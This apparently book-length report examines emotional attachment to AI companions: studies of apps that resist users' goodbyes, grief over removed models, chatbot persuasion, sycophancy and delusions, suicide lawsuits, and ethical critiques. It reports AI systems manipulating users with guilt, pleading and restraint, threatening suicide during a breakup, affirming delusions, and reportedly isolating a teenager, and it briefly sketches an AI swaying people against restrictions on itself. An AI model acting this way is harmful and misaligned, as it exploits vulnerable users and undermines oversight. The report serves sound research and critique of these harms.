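OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, which gave it a way to catch the next such update, but there is little evidence that models in general have improved. In 2026, Shapira and colleagues cited work from 2025 that still found sycophancy in leading systems. Their own tests used public reward models, and Chu and colleagues studied GPT-4.1, so neither study covers the best models of late 2026. Warmth had been rising across models up to 2025.

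Developers now deliberately adjust a model's personality in a stage called character training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, as of 2026 researchers don't know the core trade-offs of character training or exactly how to study them. The book argues that they need to learn this to understand how companies change models to maximise engagement.

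A lower sycophancy score wouldn't show that a chatbot had stopped encouraging attachment. Sycophancy tests usually measure whether a model gives in when a user is wrong, and a chatbot could pass them all while telling Daniel every night how much it had looked forward to hearing from him. Sycophancy and warmth rose together when Kirk and colleagues steered Llama, but a developer could train a model to correct people's mistakes and still act like a devoted friend. People might trust that model more because it sometimes disagreed with them.

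## Leaving and losing an AI companion

People often tell a chatbot that they are about to leave, which gives it a chance to delay them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al.) searched chat logs for phrases such as "goodbye" and "gtg". People said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, and the rate passed 50% in some of the longest.

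### How apps reply to a goodbye

In 2025, researchers audited six companion apps to see how they respond when a user says goodbye. They used GPT-4o to simulate the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers sorted them by hand.

PolyBuzz tried to keep the user from leaving in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The published average of 37.4% excludes Flourish. Including it would lower the average to 31%. Each conversation was new, so the apps did this without any history with the user.

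The researchers then tested five of the tactics on American adults. In one experiment, they measured how long people stayed after the reply. In another, people read a single exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of replies from the five apps | Average time stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
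| Neutral | A plain farewell | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Guilt about leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 12.8% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Appeal to need | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 7.9% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 7.4% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 5.8% | 98 seconds | 43 |
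| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 5.0% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as if nothing had happened | 1.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

Some replies used more than one tactic, so the shares add up to slightly more than 37.4%. The most common tactic is also one of the mildest, since a friend might say "You're leaving already?" without meaning to pressure anyone. Restraint and appeals to need are harder to excuse, and they appeared in at most 13% of replies.

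The audit doesn't show who, if anyone, planned these replies. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. Users create the characters on Character.AI, so a vampire may grab the user's arm because a teenager wrote him as jealous. The behaviour could also come from a company's instructions or from training on engagement. Even unplanned replies would be engineered attachment if a company kept them because they made people attached to the app.

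### Curiosity, anger and politeness

In the experiment on whether people stayed, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. They then had to send a farewell, received one of the six replies, and could leave or carry on for up to ten more minutes. They sent an average of 0.23 more messages after a neutral goodbye and 3.6 after the promise of "one more thing". The researchers' claim that such replies raise engagement by up to 14 times comes from this comparison. It sounds dramatic because people wrote almost nothing after the neutral goodbye.

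The researchers asked people about enjoyment, guilt, curiosity and anger, and checked which of these statistically explained the extra engagement. Enjoyment did not explain it, but curiosity did after the "one more thing" tactic. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time, probably because angry people wrote a quick retort and left. One told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

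A repeat experiment with 1,160 people tested only the "one more thing" reply. After a 15-minute chat, the reply raised curiosity from 52 to 68 points out of 100, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. It worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen, so it seems to work even without much of a bond.

Some people also kept talking out of politeness. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply. About 43% answered politely, and 75% said again that they wanted to go, though they all count as engaged in the figures above.

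A minute and a half is a short delay, and the participants were paid strangers whom the researchers had told to say goodbye. Someone who hears the promise of "one more thing" every night may learn that it is never worth waiting for. A 2026 summary of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* adds that people who perceived an intent to manipulate them were less likely to stay out of curiosity. But few people seem to mind this tactic. It kept people longest and, unlike restraint or pleading, did not make them significantly more inclined to quit the app, criticise it or hold the company liable. A company that tracked only usage and complaints would therefore have good reason to keep using it.

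### The urge to give care

De Freitas has since proposed another reason leaving can be hard. The attachment system leads a distressed person to look for comfort, and a separate caregiving system leads people to offer comfort when someone else seems distressed, as a parent does when a baby cries. A companion that says it is afraid of being alone appeals to both systems. A user who leaves at that point gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who seems to need help.

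The experiment with Jessie gives this idea little support. "I exist solely for you" kept people in the conversation for 42 seconds, the shortest time of the five tactics, and guilt explained none of the extra engagement. But people rarely feel responsible for someone they met 15 minutes ago, so the experiment was a poor test of whether the idea applies to someone who has used a companion for two years.

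One of De Freitas's two untested predictions is that pleading will work better on people who are more attached. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to spend several weeks with either a companion that remembers them and confides in them or a more impersonal one, then having both companions plead when the person says goodbye. The comparison of five-minute and fifteen-minute chats doesn't settle the question, because the companions in it used the "one more thing" reply, which appeals to curiosity rather than care.

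The second prediction would test his suggestion that caring for an AI draws people away from their friends. If he is right, feeling responsible for the AI, or guilty about leaving it, should explain part of the link between using a companion and seeing less of other people, even after researchers account for the comfort the person gets from it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) also lists companions' tendency to make users protective of them as a potentially harmful trait, and presents this as a hypothesis to test.

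### Accounts from users

Researchers can use interviews to study people who have been in relationships with AI companions for months. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Ten were still in one. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat history, so the researchers could read what the companions had written.

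Several companions sent messages asking users for care. A student told his that he was tired of studying, and it replied that this had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He stopped talking about his studies and asked what was worrying it. Another participant said her companion kept asking whether she really loved him, no matter how often she swore she did. A third had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything".

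In the most extreme case, a woman tried to break up with a Character.AI character who had become possessive, and he threatened to kill himself. The threat frightened her, even though she knew he wasn't real. When she started talking to him, she didn't know that another user had based him on a book character with a mental illness. The case is therefore weak evidence that anyone at the company designed him to make such threats, though the platform did let him threaten suicide when a user tried to leave.

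Chen and Hiniker write that these systems "are designed to hold onto users tightly". They studied what companions wrote and how it felt to users, but did not see any company's instructions or training data. Their 16 volunteers came from Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and the researchers approached some of them because they had already posted about their relationships. People with dramatic stories are more likely to post them, so the study shows that these things happen but not how often.

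For *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding those that were purely role-play. In 63% of the histories, the user at some point showed a behaviour that the researchers associate with relying on an AI too much, such as repeatedly seeking support. Visible harm to the user or their relationships appeared in 12 histories (10.5%). The true rate of harm could be higher or lower, because the users chose to donate their chats and transcripts leave out most of a user's life.

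Many people stop using AI companions. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered a follow-up survey about a year later. Of those 439, 108 (about a quarter) no longer used chatbots at all. The other 743 did not reply, and some of them had probably stopped too.

### Replika's change in 2023

A user can also lose a companion without choosing to leave. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks, but without warning it also removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, worldwide. Companions that had flirted with their users for months now answered "let's change the subject".

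De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. Software that classifies the emotion in a text counted about 23 negative posts a day before the update and 141 after it. Much of the increase came from people posting four times as often, but the share of posts that were negative also rose, from roughly 25% to 38%. That share had not risen over the same weeks of 2022. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, still under 1% of the total.

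Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, but people complain about any product that gets worse. To separate grief from annoyance, the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 described losing it altogether. These users could still open the app and talk to a companion with the same name and face, but many felt it was no longer the same one.

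The researchers call this identity discontinuity. Earlier work in psychology and philosophy suggests that we judge whether someone is still the same person mostly by their character and less by their memories. That would explain why a companion that remembers everything but has turned cold can seem like a stranger. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey taken soon after the change, in which users who saw a bigger break in their companion's identity reported more mourning and worse mental health.

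De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 companion users to imagine an update to their companion. Those who imagined it turning cold scored 51 out of 100 for mourning, compared with 8 for those who imagined it staying the same. The option to go back to the old version lowered the score from 51 to 39. In another experiment, even an upgrade that only improved the companion's language skills raised mourning from 14 to 21, and an upgrade that let the companion love 600 other users at once raised mourning to 40. Because users were predicting their reactions to an imagined loss, the order of the scores is more informative than their size.

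In March 2023, seven weeks after the change, Replika let anyone who had joined before 1 February return to the old version.

### Losing GPT-4o

OpenAI met a similar reaction in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users who thought of GPT-4o as a friend or partner protested. According to The Guardian, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and that removing old models so suddenly had been a mistake.

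De Freitas, Castelo and their colleagues compared the two events in *Mourning the Loss of AI Companions*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026. According to De Freitas's summary of the results, both led to a backlash on Reddit, but Replika's users expressed more sadness, showed more signs of poor mental health and more often described a sense of total loss. In both groups, people who wrote about the chatbot as an attachment figure were more likely to show poor mental health and to want the old version back.

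The difference between the two groups is unsurprising, because most people use ChatGPT for practical tasks, while Replika's users had sought a companion. The changes also differed, since a Replika that refused to flirt seemed to be rejecting its user, while GPT-5 was a new model with a different manner. The similarity within each group is more informative because it suggests that the user's bond with a product matters more than whether the company sells it as a companion. But this is a correlation, and people who were already struggling may have been more likely to become attached.

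OpenAI restored GPT-4o after the protests, then retired it in February 2026. The Guardian's *OpenAI retired its most seductive chatbot* (2026) described users as angry and grieving. By then, one Reddit community for people with AI partners had 48,000 members, and many of them found that the newer models lacked emotion and understanding. According to Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal*, OpenAI said it had built GPT-4o's warmth into its newer models. But four people with AI companions told Semafor either that this hadn't replaced what they had lost or that others were mourning GPT-4o. One woman, who considered herself married to her ChatGPT companion, was working with a human therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight.

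*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that some users try to rebuild their companion after an update by writing instructions to restore its old behaviour or by moving it to another company's AI.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on such losses. The researchers compiled 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company shut down, restricted or changed an AI that people used for companionship. For 19 of these, they analysed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal feeling rose straight after a change, even when the researchers allowed for trends in unrelated communities. Several kinds of distress rose more when the change took away something the relationship depended on.

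The method probably exaggerates how upsetting a typical update is. Do and colleagues included a change only if users lost access completely or someone had documented a negative reaction to it. They also measured the language of whole communities, and different people post in an angry week than in a quiet one. And 14 days is too short to distinguish lasting harm from temporary pain like that after a breakup.

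### When users object to a safer model

Half of the 30 changes were made for safety or compliance, a category that includes copyright claims and app-store policies. Companies therefore often cause distress through measures meant to prevent harm. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) predicts more such losses as regulations require protection for vulnerable users.

Suppose OpenAI found that ChatGPT was too quick to take Daniel's side against his brother, and trained the next version to question him more. The change might be good for him, but he could experience it as a friend suddenly turning cold. He might write an angry post, cancel his subscription and move to a less careful company, leaving him worse protected than before the change. The most attached users would be the most likely to react this way, so a company may first lose the users it most wants to protect.

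His anger would be poor evidence about whether the change was right, because people protest losing things that harm them as well as things that help them. But a company can't dismiss the protest. Some of Replika's users were adults who had paid for a feature that the regulator objected to out of concern for children, and stricter age checks alone might have let them keep it.

Do and colleagues classify the removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 as ordinary product development, not as the safety measure people often suppose it was. A clearer example of a safety measure is the system OpenAI introduced to send sensitive conversations, particularly those involving distress, to a different model. Some users complained that it interrupted them and took them away from the model they preferred. Sending distressed users to the model that handles distress best makes sense for safety, but it can feel to them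 like being handed to a stranger when they are most vulnerable.

Withdrawing a model becomes harder the longer a company waits. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o before many people could have grown used to it. By the time it retired GPT-4o altogether, some users had spent more than a year with the model.

Replika compromised by restoring the old version for existing users but not offering it to new ones. This prevents new bonds of the same kind without breaking the old ones. The approach makes sense for a feature that is mainly a risk to newcomers, such as children who find sexual content, but less sense if the harm builds up with use, because the people who keep the feature are the ones it has affected most.

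Companies could also give more notice. In 20 of the 30 cases, users had no adequate warning, and in 22 the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export old conversations. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, a warning before an AI interaction ended reduced people's sense of loss, especially among the more attached. But a notice period also prolongs any risk the company is trying to remove. After a 14-year-old user's suicide and the legal pressure that followed, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November. Until then, it limited their open-ended chat to two hours a day.

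## Influence on decisions and harm in a crisis

A person attached enough to a chatbot to grieve its loss may also find it hard to ignore its recommendations. That would give the chatbot, or the company that runs it, some power over what the person does. Experiments show that chatbots can change people's opinions and intentions, but nearly all the participants were using the chatbot for the first time.

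Suppose Daniel, the hospital porter, has talked to ChatGPT most nights for a year and is wondering whether to lend his brother £2,000. ChatGPT could use what he has told it to choose the argument most likely to sway him, such as one that appeals to his guilt about an old quarrel. He may also trust its advice because earlier advice was good, or be reluctant to go against a companion whose approval he values. And if he no longer talks to anyone else about money, nobody will tell him if the advice is bad.

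### Private information

People who confide in a chatbot give it information it can use to tailor arguments to them. In the British experiment by Kirk and colleagues, participants who discussed personal matters rated their comfort with sharing private information with the model 6.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who debated policy. The gap grew from about 4 points in the first week to 9 in the fourth.

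So far, though, personal details have made chatbots only slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models that argued for a set position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. Some models used the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and some also used details such as age, gender and party. This personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average, and no version of it added more than one point.

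The result is more reassuring about targeted political messages than about AI companions. A voter's age and party give a model far less information than a year of Daniel's late-night messages, and private knowledge may matter more for a decision about a brother than for one about housing policy.

### Persuasion by volume of facts

The models in that study persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. A model told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience, did worse than the basic instruction. If rapport were the main source of a chatbot's influence, deep canvassing should have done better.

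Many of the factual claims were wrong. One version of GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use facts, and 78% of the time when it was given other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive.

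Newer models can be more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several models with elite competitive debaters and professional face-to-face fundraisers. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 more than the fundraisers. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed. In a further experiment, people who had talked to AI gave 21p more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group, while those who had talked to a fundraiser gave 7p more.

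Five to ten months later, AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. But participants had only a few conversations with the AI, whereas a companion could return to the subject every evening. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research. They also note that their persuaders were strangers, and that messages from people we know can be unusually effective.

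Whether participants felt a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Someone who relies on a companion because its advice has always seemed sound may therefore not know how good that advice was.

### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot can also influence a decision by approving of what the user already wants to do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The tests included posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. When the forum had decided the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

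The researchers then ran three experiments on how such approval affects people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows the difference an approving reply made, on scales of 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
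|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Of the participants who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Participants also trusted the approving AI more and were more willing to use it again.

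The effect was smallest in the live chats, which are closest to ordinary use. It is also harder to call a mistake there, because some of those participants may have been in the right. Since every reply either approved or disapproved, we can't tell from the experiments how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism that prompted people to apologise. Even so, half a point after one short chat is substantial for someone who has such chats every week. If Daniel asks ChatGPT about each argument with his brother, small shifts towards his own side could eventually estrange them.

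The warm, human-like replies had no more effect on people's judgement than the machine-like ones. Calling the adviser human rather than AI made no difference either, although people trusted a supposed human more. The replies influenced judgement more among people who considered the adviser objective. That suggests the danger in a single exchange comes less from affection for the chatbot than from mistaking its agreement for a neutral opinion.

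### Whether attachment itself increases compliance

No experiment has yet shown that attachment, separately from good arguments or flattery, makes people do what a chatbot recommends, though there are reasons to expect that it does. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) draws on research showing that people are more inclined to agree to a request from someone they like. But liking a stranger with a warm tone is weaker than the attachment that can form over a year of companionship.

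The British experiment comes closest to testing whether an AI's warmth influences people's decisions. A warm model raised participants' reliance by 2.7 points out of 100 compared with a cold one. The reliance score included whether people acted on the AI's advice, but also whether they used information from it or wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions. The scores were self-reported, and the models did not give everyone the same advice. The warmer models were also more sycophantic, which could explain the whole difference.

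Talking about personal matters had a larger effect, raising reliance by 8.6 points compared with debating policy, and the gap widened over the month. But this may only be because people find more to act on in a conversation about their own career than in one about national policy.

Some evidence on isolation comes from an experiment in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025), in which one AI tried to persuade a participant while a second AI played a fellow listener. People changed their minds more when the second AI came to agree with the argument, and most of all when the session also included an icebreaker chat. They changed their minds less when it kept disagreeing, so even an artificial dissenter gave some protection. Someone who discusses decisions only with a companion doesn't have that protection.

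There is even less evidence on fear of losing approval, and most of it comes from interviews. One student stopped talking about his studies so that he could comfort his AI companion, but no experiment has established how often people change their behaviour for a companion's sake or whether this extends to decisions about money or work.

A better test would hold the advice constant. After people had used a companion for several months, researchers could have it give a scripted recommendation for one of two equally good charities. Other participants would get the same script from an equally capable chatbot they had never used. If more people followed the advice when it came from their own companion, and the most attached did so most often, the relationship itself would be increasing the advice's influence.

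### Users who hand over decisions to Claude

Records of ordinary use show people inviting this sort of influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with it during one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or take actions they would not have chosen. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe potential for the other two was rarer. When moderate cases are included, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had some potential for harm of this kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

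Some users asked Claude to write their romantic messages word for word, and it told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Others asked it to judge a partner, and it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story. Users seldom objected. A human friend might do the same, but would often have met the partner.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In about one conversation in 2,100, users had adopted a false belief and, in some cases, acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In about one in 5,600, they had done something they regretted, such as sending a message Claude had drafted. One typical comment was "I should have listened to my own intuition". The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret taking a chatbot's advice won't tell the chatbot. Anthropic, which makes Claude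 and employed two of the researchers at the time of the study, stresses that Claude's influence is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

Severe attachment appeared in about one conversation in 1,200, according to The Decoder. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, signs of actual harm were more common when users were more attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. Both were more strongly linked to harm than users' vulnerability or their dependence on Claude.

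This is the best real-world evidence that attachment increases a chatbot's influence, but there is another explanation. The researchers could detect harm only if a user mentioned it, and people who are attached to Claude probably tell it more about their lives. They would then seem to be harmed more often even if they followed its advice no more than anyone else. The researchers also ran the classifier on single conversations, so they couldn't determine whether the attachment came before the deference.

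Users often liked these exchanges. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with potential for harm and those in which users had adopted a false belief both got a higher share of approving ratings than average. Ratings fell well below average only when users regretted an action or recognised that a judgement wasn't their own. People notice when a message to an ex-partner backfires, but someone newly convinced that a colleague is spying on them may feel grateful for the help.

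### Steering many people at once

Safety researchers worry about what a company, a government or an AI could do with influence over millions of people. Suppose a few chatbots become confidants to much of a country. Before an election, the company behind one of them adjusts the model to mention one party's failures slightly more often when users complain about rent or hospital waits. It may do this under pressure from a government. No single reply stands out, and users rarely compare replies. In another version, an AI with aims of its own uses people's trust, without any human telling it to, to get them to oppose restrictions on it.

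Parts of this scenario have good evidence behind them, and others have almost none.

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Many people confide in a few systems | Good. Surveys put emotional or mental health use at between one in ten and one in six American adults |
| A developer can change how a model treats all its users at once | Good. OpenAI did this by accident in April 2025 |
| A conversation with AI can shift opinions and small donations | Good. Large randomised experiments show it |
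| The shift lasts | Weak. About 2 points of 13 remained after five to ten months |
| Repeated conversations sustain or increase it | Conjecture |
| Attachment makes people easier to steer | Conjecture, with some support from correlations |
| Users don't notice | Mixed. Participants failed to spot false claims, but users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days |
| A company or government uses companions this way | Conjecture |
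| An AI does so for its own ends | Conjecture |

The scenario depends heavily on repeated conversations and attachment. If a tenth of an electorate had one persuasive conversation and 1.9 points of the effect lasted, the electorate's average opinion would move by about 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. That could matter in a very close vote, but ordinary campaigns also shift opinion a little. Daily conversations with a trusted AI companion might shift opinion far more, or people might lose interest and change the subject.

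Attachment could also provide an audience for anyone who wanted to use AI in this way. Persuasive models are already cheap. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small Llama model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by having a second model choose the most convincing of its draft replies. An audience is harder to get, because few people will discuss policy with a machine for a quarter of an hour unless someone pays them, but the maker of a popular companion already has users who come back every night.

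Competition might do little to limit the danger. Rival chatbots could argue the other side, but someone attached to one companion is unlikely to ask another for a second opinion. The companies that supply the models would also still decide which positions the models argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their 2026 study that this could concentrate influence in those companies even if everyone had equal access to the best models.

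The most speculative concern is that an AI might pursue its own ends. Training can produce targeted manipulation that nobody asked for, as in the experiment where a small model learned to encourage harmful urges only in gullible simulated users. But that model was earning good ratings and had no plan to gain power. Sharma and colleagues raise a slower possibility, based on an argument by Kulveit and colleagues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy and culture as AI takes over their roles. If people who let AI make their choices get more done than others, important work could come to reflect human values less, without anyone intending it.

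### Suicides and lawsuits

Some families believe that a chatbot's influence contributed to a death. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide, and his mother sued the maker of Character.AI in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of the case, she alleged that he had formed a strong attachment to one of the app's characters, withdrawn from life offline and come to see the chatbot as a romantic partner. Character.AI expressed its condolences and argued in court that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, leaving open whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

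The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that over months of conversation ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. In Senate testimony that Shi and colleagues quote, the family said the chatbot had claimed to know him better than his brother did and had told him it was "Still listening. Still your friend."

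OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had thought about suicide before he used it, and that he had violated the terms of use by evading its safeguards.

Much of what each side claims could be true at once. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and, in between, send messages that make a teenager less likely to talk to his parents. If the family's account is right, the case combines several routes of influence, since he trusted the system and told it his worst thoughts, and it encouraged him to keep them from others. But a complaint and a company's reply each present the messages that best support their own side.

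Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

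### Delusions

Other people have come to believe things that a chatbot confirmed or elaborated. The New York Times reported in August 2025 on Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent about 300 hours over three weeks discussing with ChatGPT what he took to be a revolutionary mathematical theory. He asked dozens of times whether the theory was real, and ChatGPT's replies reassured him that it was. He began to doubt it after Google's Gemini responded that it was very unlikely to be true. This outside opinion weakened the effect, as the dissenting artificial listener did in Sasaki's experiment.

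Sharma and colleagues found similar exchanges in the Claude data. Users took ordinary coincidences as evidence that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them. Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the users came back with larger suspicions. In other conversations, Claude affirmed that users were prophets or divine beings. Claude rarely invented such beliefs outright. More often, it endorsed a belief the user had brought to the conversation, and the belief then grew.

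Journalists and some clinicians call this "AI psychosis", although it isn't a diagnosis. In *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions of Users*, Harrison Dupré (2026) describes a paper in JMIR Mental Health that links emotional relationships with chatbots to worsening symptoms, addiction-like attachment, harmful advice and self-harm. The headline's claim that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm goes further than the link the paper describes. The paper draws on existing research and also discusses possible benefits, such as short-term relief from loneliness.

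It is especially hard to establish whether a chatbot caused a person's delusions. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep little, talk for hours and feel chosen for a mission, and a chatbot is available all night. In that case, the illness would explain the heavy chatbot use. The chatbot could still make the episode worse, because most friends would eventually object or call a doctor, while an agreeable chatbot might help the person write a manifesto about the mission.

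### How many people are affected

In October 2025, when ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, OpenAI published estimates of how many of them show signs of serious trouble in a given week.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
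| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These are estimates of how many people in crisis use ChatGPT, not of how many it has harmed. Some of the 1.2 million with suicidal plans may have received help they would not have sought elsewhere. About one in twenty American adults has serious thoughts of suicide each year, so any product this popular will have many users in danger.

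The signs are also so rare that a small error rate could distort the percentages. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those errors would account for two thirds of a figure of 0.15%. The system could also miss people who hide their plans or only hint at them. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure. The figure for attachment depends on how the company defines it, and a stricter or looser definition could change the figure several-fold.

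Lawsuits and news reports cannot provide a rate of harm either, because they describe some of the cases but don't count the similar people who used a chatbot and came to no harm. Families and reporters also find cases more easily when the person left long transcripts, and a death is more newsworthy if it followed months of conversation with ChatGPT.

Some users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 people in a population of 800 million would die by suicide each year. The number among ChatGPT's users could be quite different, since they aren't a random sample of humanity, but it would certainly be large. Hundreds of suicides among users could therefore occur whether chatbots increase the overall risk, reduce it or leave it unchanged. A transcript can still be strong evidence about an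 individual death, particularly if it shows the chatbot encouraging suicide.

The same difficulty applies to reports of lives saved. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them, or 3%, volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. They deserve to be taken as seriously as the bereaved families, and someone who was about to act may well know what stopped them. But the survey had no comparison group and could not include anyone who had died. The students also used a much older system that combined GPT-3 with scripted replies.

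Companies could produce better evidence by randomising who gets a new model first. When OpenAI changes how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, it could initially give the new version to a random half of users. With consent and strict privacy controls, independent researchers could then compare hospital admissions for self-harm between the two groups. These admissions are rare, so the comparison would need millions of users, which few organisations besides the largest chatbot companies have.

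## Whether engineering attachment is wrong

Evidence of harm doesn't settle whether engineering attachment is wrong. A surgeon can harm a patient without wronging them, and a man who reads his flatmate's diary wrongs her even if she never finds out. Critics of artificial companions, many of whom wrote about robots before chatbots became popular, argue that these products deceive, manipulate or exploit the people who use them. Defenders reply that adults are entitled to choose their own attachments.

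None of the critics' arguments shows that engineering attachment is always wrong. Therapists set out to form a bond with their patients, and few people object. The arguments are stronger against particular designs, such as an AI companion that pleads with its user not to leave.

### Deception

Weizenbaum came to criticize the idea his own program had inspired. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not take over roles that depend on respect, understanding and love between people. Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to machines, later objected to robots that laugh, cry or express concern, because they make a one-sided relationship seem mutual. Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* quotes her as writing that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love".

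Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, developed the argument more fully. He was writing about products such as Sony's robot dog AIBO, which promotional material called "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Applied to chatbots, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A companion's words suggest that it cares about the user.
2. It doesn't care, because it has no feelings.
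3. Most of the comfort it gives depends on the user believing, consciously or not, that it does care.
4. It is wrong to design a product that works by encouraging a false belief.
5. So it is wrong to design companions that seem to care.

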